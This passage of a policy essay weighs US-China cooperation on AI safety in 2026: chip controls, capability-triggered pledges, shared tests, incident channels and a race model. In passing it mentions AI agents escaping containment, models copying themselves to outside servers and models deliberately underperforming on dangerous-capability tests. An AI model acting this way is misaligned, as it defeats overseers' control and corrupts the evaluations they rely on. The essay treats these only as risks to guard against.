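Such a delay is valuable if testers and regulators use it to prepare. It could be harmful if Chinese labs ignored the danger in the meantime and then caught up quickly, because they might face several dangerous abilities at once.

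The controls seem to slow Chinese labs. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese labs still train their best models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad. Congressional projections suggest that China will make an equivalent of Nvidia's H200 chip in 2028. Graylin thinks the controls are a real burden on Chinese companies but that tightening them further would achieve less, since the companies are now organised around the chip shortage. Their workarounds will remain even if Washington later relaxes the controls.

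Chinese labs argue that more chips would make them safer by letting them run more safety tests. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses five for safety tests. If it got another 100 and kept the same proportions, it would add five units for safety tests and 95 for everything else, including training more powerful models. More chips would therefore improve safety only if the lab changed its priorities or accepted conditions on how it used the chips.

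Under this reading, it would be better to ask companies for promises that take effect only when a model reaches a stated level of ability. A company could agree, for example, to withhold a model's weights if the model could escape a standard test environment without help. An executive who sincerely thinks such a model is years away gives up almost nothing by agreeing now. Zhipu and MiniMax have already accepted the principle by joining the Seoul commitments. If an executive who says it is too early to worry also refused to name any level that would justify worrying, the company's distance from the frontier would look more like an excuse.

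### Which measures help under every reading?

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure. "Yes" in the last column means the measure would do some good whichever reading is right, not that it would be enough.

| Measure | Executives are constrained | They worry little | Business comes first | Chinese models are too far behind | Useful under all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests for dangerous abilities | Make raising risks a routine task | Provide evidence labs can check | Help sales if buyers accept the results | Show when a model becomes dangerous | Yes |
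| Incident reports with agreed definitions | Help if reporting is safe | Show that the danger is real | Help companies avoid costly failures | Warn of what is coming | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Politically easy | Require no belief in loss of control | Protect sales | Already relevant to current models | Yes |
| Government talks | Provide official cover | Weak unless they bring evidence | Help if rules follow | Allow early planning | Partly |
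| Contact between researchers | Needs official approval | Strong | Weak | Strong | Partly |
| Buyers' conditions and liability | Give a non-political reason to act | Change conduct more than beliefs | Strong | Weak on future dangers | Partly |
| Promises tied to model ability | Help if officials approve | Easy to sign and forget | Weak without enforcement | Strong | Partly |
| Tighter chip controls | Make caution look like an American demand | Increase distrust | Encourage cheap, efficient models | Delay both danger and concern | No |
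| Public appeals to executives | Could endanger them | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | No |

The measures marked "Yes" don't depend on knowing what any executive privately believes. Safeguards against misuse are the easiest of the three for everyone to accept, but they would not by themselves prevent loss of control. A programme limited to what everyone accepts could therefore neglect loss of control, the danger executives talk about least.

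### Safety in parallel

Sheehan published his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. He thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably impossible for now. He proposes that each country reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. Contact between them should help both build safer systems and let each see what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, leaders in each country will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win.

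Sheehan would start by exchanging methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it, so he suggests weighing the benefit to safety against the gain in ability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. If technical details were too sensitive to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing.

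Sheehan's proposal holds up well under the different readings because it relies on governments' self-interest rather than executives' private fears. It also doesn't require trust. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger "very seriously", but Sheehan argues that a long conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and how to guard against it.

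This tests officials better than it tests companies. China's negotiators might understand loss of control thoroughly while its labs do little about it. Graylin saw roughly this contrast between safety institutions and companies in Shanghai. American negotiators should therefore ask what officials think, what the labs must do, and who checks that they do it.

Sheehan would reject a deal in which China offered safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks safety work is too hard to do well as a half-hearted concession. The constraint reading gives another reason to reject it, since a Chinese engineer who wanted more testing would be in a weaker position at home if testing became a concession to the Americans.

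Under the business reading, a limited exchange looks more promising. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying Washington to remove them from its lists of restricted companies, and Graylin suggests a conditional trial in which Washington removes a few non-sensitive companies. He considers this reversible and easy to verify. In return, Washington could ask for something it can check, such as published test results, without judging the companies' sincerity. This would give Washington no leverage over Huawei, which has accepted that it will stay on the lists.

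### A common vocabulary and common tests

The most practical proposal Graylin heard came from a session on cooperation over AGI. It drew on private international law, which lets countries with different laws handle disputes that cross their borders. On this view, the two countries don't need the same rules for AI if they can agree on how their systems connect. They could define types of incident, agree what a report should contain and decide which incidents are urgent. They could also use some of the same tests and recognise each other's results.

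Graylin's precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, though both expected to remain adversaries, set rules to keep encounters between their ships from escalating.

Definitions matter because one country can classify an escaped agent as loss of control and the other as a software fault, and because the Chinese term *anquan*, which means both safety and security, also covers political content. Without agreed definitions, one government might send an alert about banned speech while the other failed to report a model that had copied itself to an outside server.

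Jointly recognised tests could be useful to executives whether or not they worry about catastrophe. A worried executive could run them because officials required it, and one who cared mainly about sales could use a single result in several markets. But developers might train their models to pass a particular test, and models may deliberately do badly when a test looks for dangerous abilities. The two sides would have to keep some questions secret and change them often, which is difficult for rivals to do together.

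Sceptics say these arrangements require little of Beijing but would have serious consequences for Washington. Removing a company from a restricted list could give it access to technology in return for only goodwill, and joint work on "safety" might make Chinese censorship look respectable. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong about the consequences. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and lets each side check something new.

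He thinks the main obstacle is that the United States lacks both negotiators able to carry out such a technical arrangement and enough domestic support to sustain it. The Chinese people he met were willing to cooperate but doubted that America would keep its word.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

China and the United States agreed in May 2026, after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, to hold official talks on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. At the end of that visit, both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

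The two governments could not agree on a name for their dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name doesn't show that the two governments plan to discuss machines far more capable than people.

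Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This is close to what Sheehan proposed in July. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

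The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen added little. Xi and Trump met there on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside energy and farm products. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) lists no new body or agreement on AI, and does not mention whether the exchange planned for November took place. The day after the meeting, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". But during the summit he had opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

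Disputes over chips also continued. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American curbs on AI chips were among the threats to the improved relationship.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its design is still vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Graylin's definitions could fill part of this gap.

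The channel also depends on companies reporting incidents. Suppose a lab has an 80% chance of recognising a serious incident and a 50% chance of then telling its government, which has a 50% chance of warning the other side. Then 20% of serious incidents would lead to a warning (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Even if both governments always passed reports on, the figure would rise only to 40%. Political fear would make a lab less likely to report an incident, and low concern would make it less likely to recognise one. Both countries would therefore need domestic rules that define what companies must report and protect companies that report it.

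### Does executive silence show that China won't slow down?

People who work on AI often tell Thompson that America can't slow down because China won't. The silence of Chinese executives is only weak evidence that China won't slow down.

An executive who isn't worried may still obey an order to slow down, and one who is worried may be unable to slow down alone. Statements and policies in China are better evidence of whether it would slow down. Eric Xu wants Chinese developers to go faster, the government has set ambitious targets for adopting AI, and state media attacked Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. Xi's repeated calls for human control point the other way, but they fall well short of an offer to slow down.

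The argument also assumes that falling behind would be worse than the danger of racing. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *R* be the expected cost to America of the extra danger it creates by racing, *W* what it would gain by racing while China slowed down, and *L* what it would lose by slowing down while China raced. If *R* lies between *W* and *L*, America should slow down when the probability *q* that China also slows down is high enough:

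*q* > (*L* − *R*) / (*L* − *W*).

Suppose racing adds a 4% chance of a catastrophe in which America would lose 1,000 points, so *R* is 40. If *W* is 20 and *L* is 60, America should slow down if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Suppose an American official puts the probability that China is willing to slow down at 60% before considering the executives' silence. The official thinks they would be this quiet 80% of the time if China were willing, and 90% of the time if it weren't. Their silence should lower the estimate only to 57%, which is still enough to favour slowing down.

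The harm from losing the race matters much more. If *L* were 200, because the winner could dominate the loser permanently, America would need to be 89% sure that China would slow down. If *L* were 45, it would need to be only 20% sure. Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent has described defeat as close to permanent domination, with China able to disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this, and says that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept.

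But Sheehan also thinks the two countries really are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In the model, this means *R* is smaller than *W*. Learning that Chinese executives were secretly worried would give America no reason to slow down, because it would gain even more by racing against a cautious rival. Only an agreement with checks and penalties, or new evidence that racing was more dangerous than either side had thought, could help.

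The argument also leaves out America's lead. If Chinese models are three to 12 months behind, America could pause for a few weeks and remain ahead even if China did not slow down. Chinese labs also learn from American models and research, so a slowdown in America might slow them somewhat too. But a long pause could use up the lead.

People in Beijing can make the same argument in reverse. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone. A Chinese official could easily conclude that America won't slow down, even if many American executives ask it to. If American executives' public statements are a poor guide to what Washington will do, Chinese executives' silence is probably an even poorer guide to Beijing's plans.

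### Do the executives' views matter?

Whether China slows AI development nationally is largely up to the Party, so what Liang Wenfeng or Eddie Wu thinks hardly matters to that decision. If Beijing ordered a slowdown, the companies would have to comply, and if it ordered them to speed up, a worried founder could do little more than delay.

China's guidance on loss of control is mostly voluntary, so company heads have considerable freedom over which tests to run, how many engineers to assign to them and whether to postpone a release. They also learn about a model's behaviour before any regulator does. Officials rely on company experts to help write technical standards, and a regulator who hears only from unworried companies may conclude there is little to regulate.

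The other objection is that people who hope for cooperation may treat silence as hidden agreement. An American negotiator who believed most Chinese founders were secretly frightened might accept a vague promise, expecting the companies to carry it out willingly. If the founders were unconcerned, they would do the minimum. The mistake could also discredit later attempts at cooperation.

Negotiators can guard against both this mistake and the opposite one, assuming indifference, by asking for things they can observe. If they propose a shared test and nobody in China is interested, America loses some time and perhaps reveals a little about its methods. But America could lose its lead if it slowed down for a year because it expected hidden allies in Chinese companies to do the same, and those allies didn't exist.
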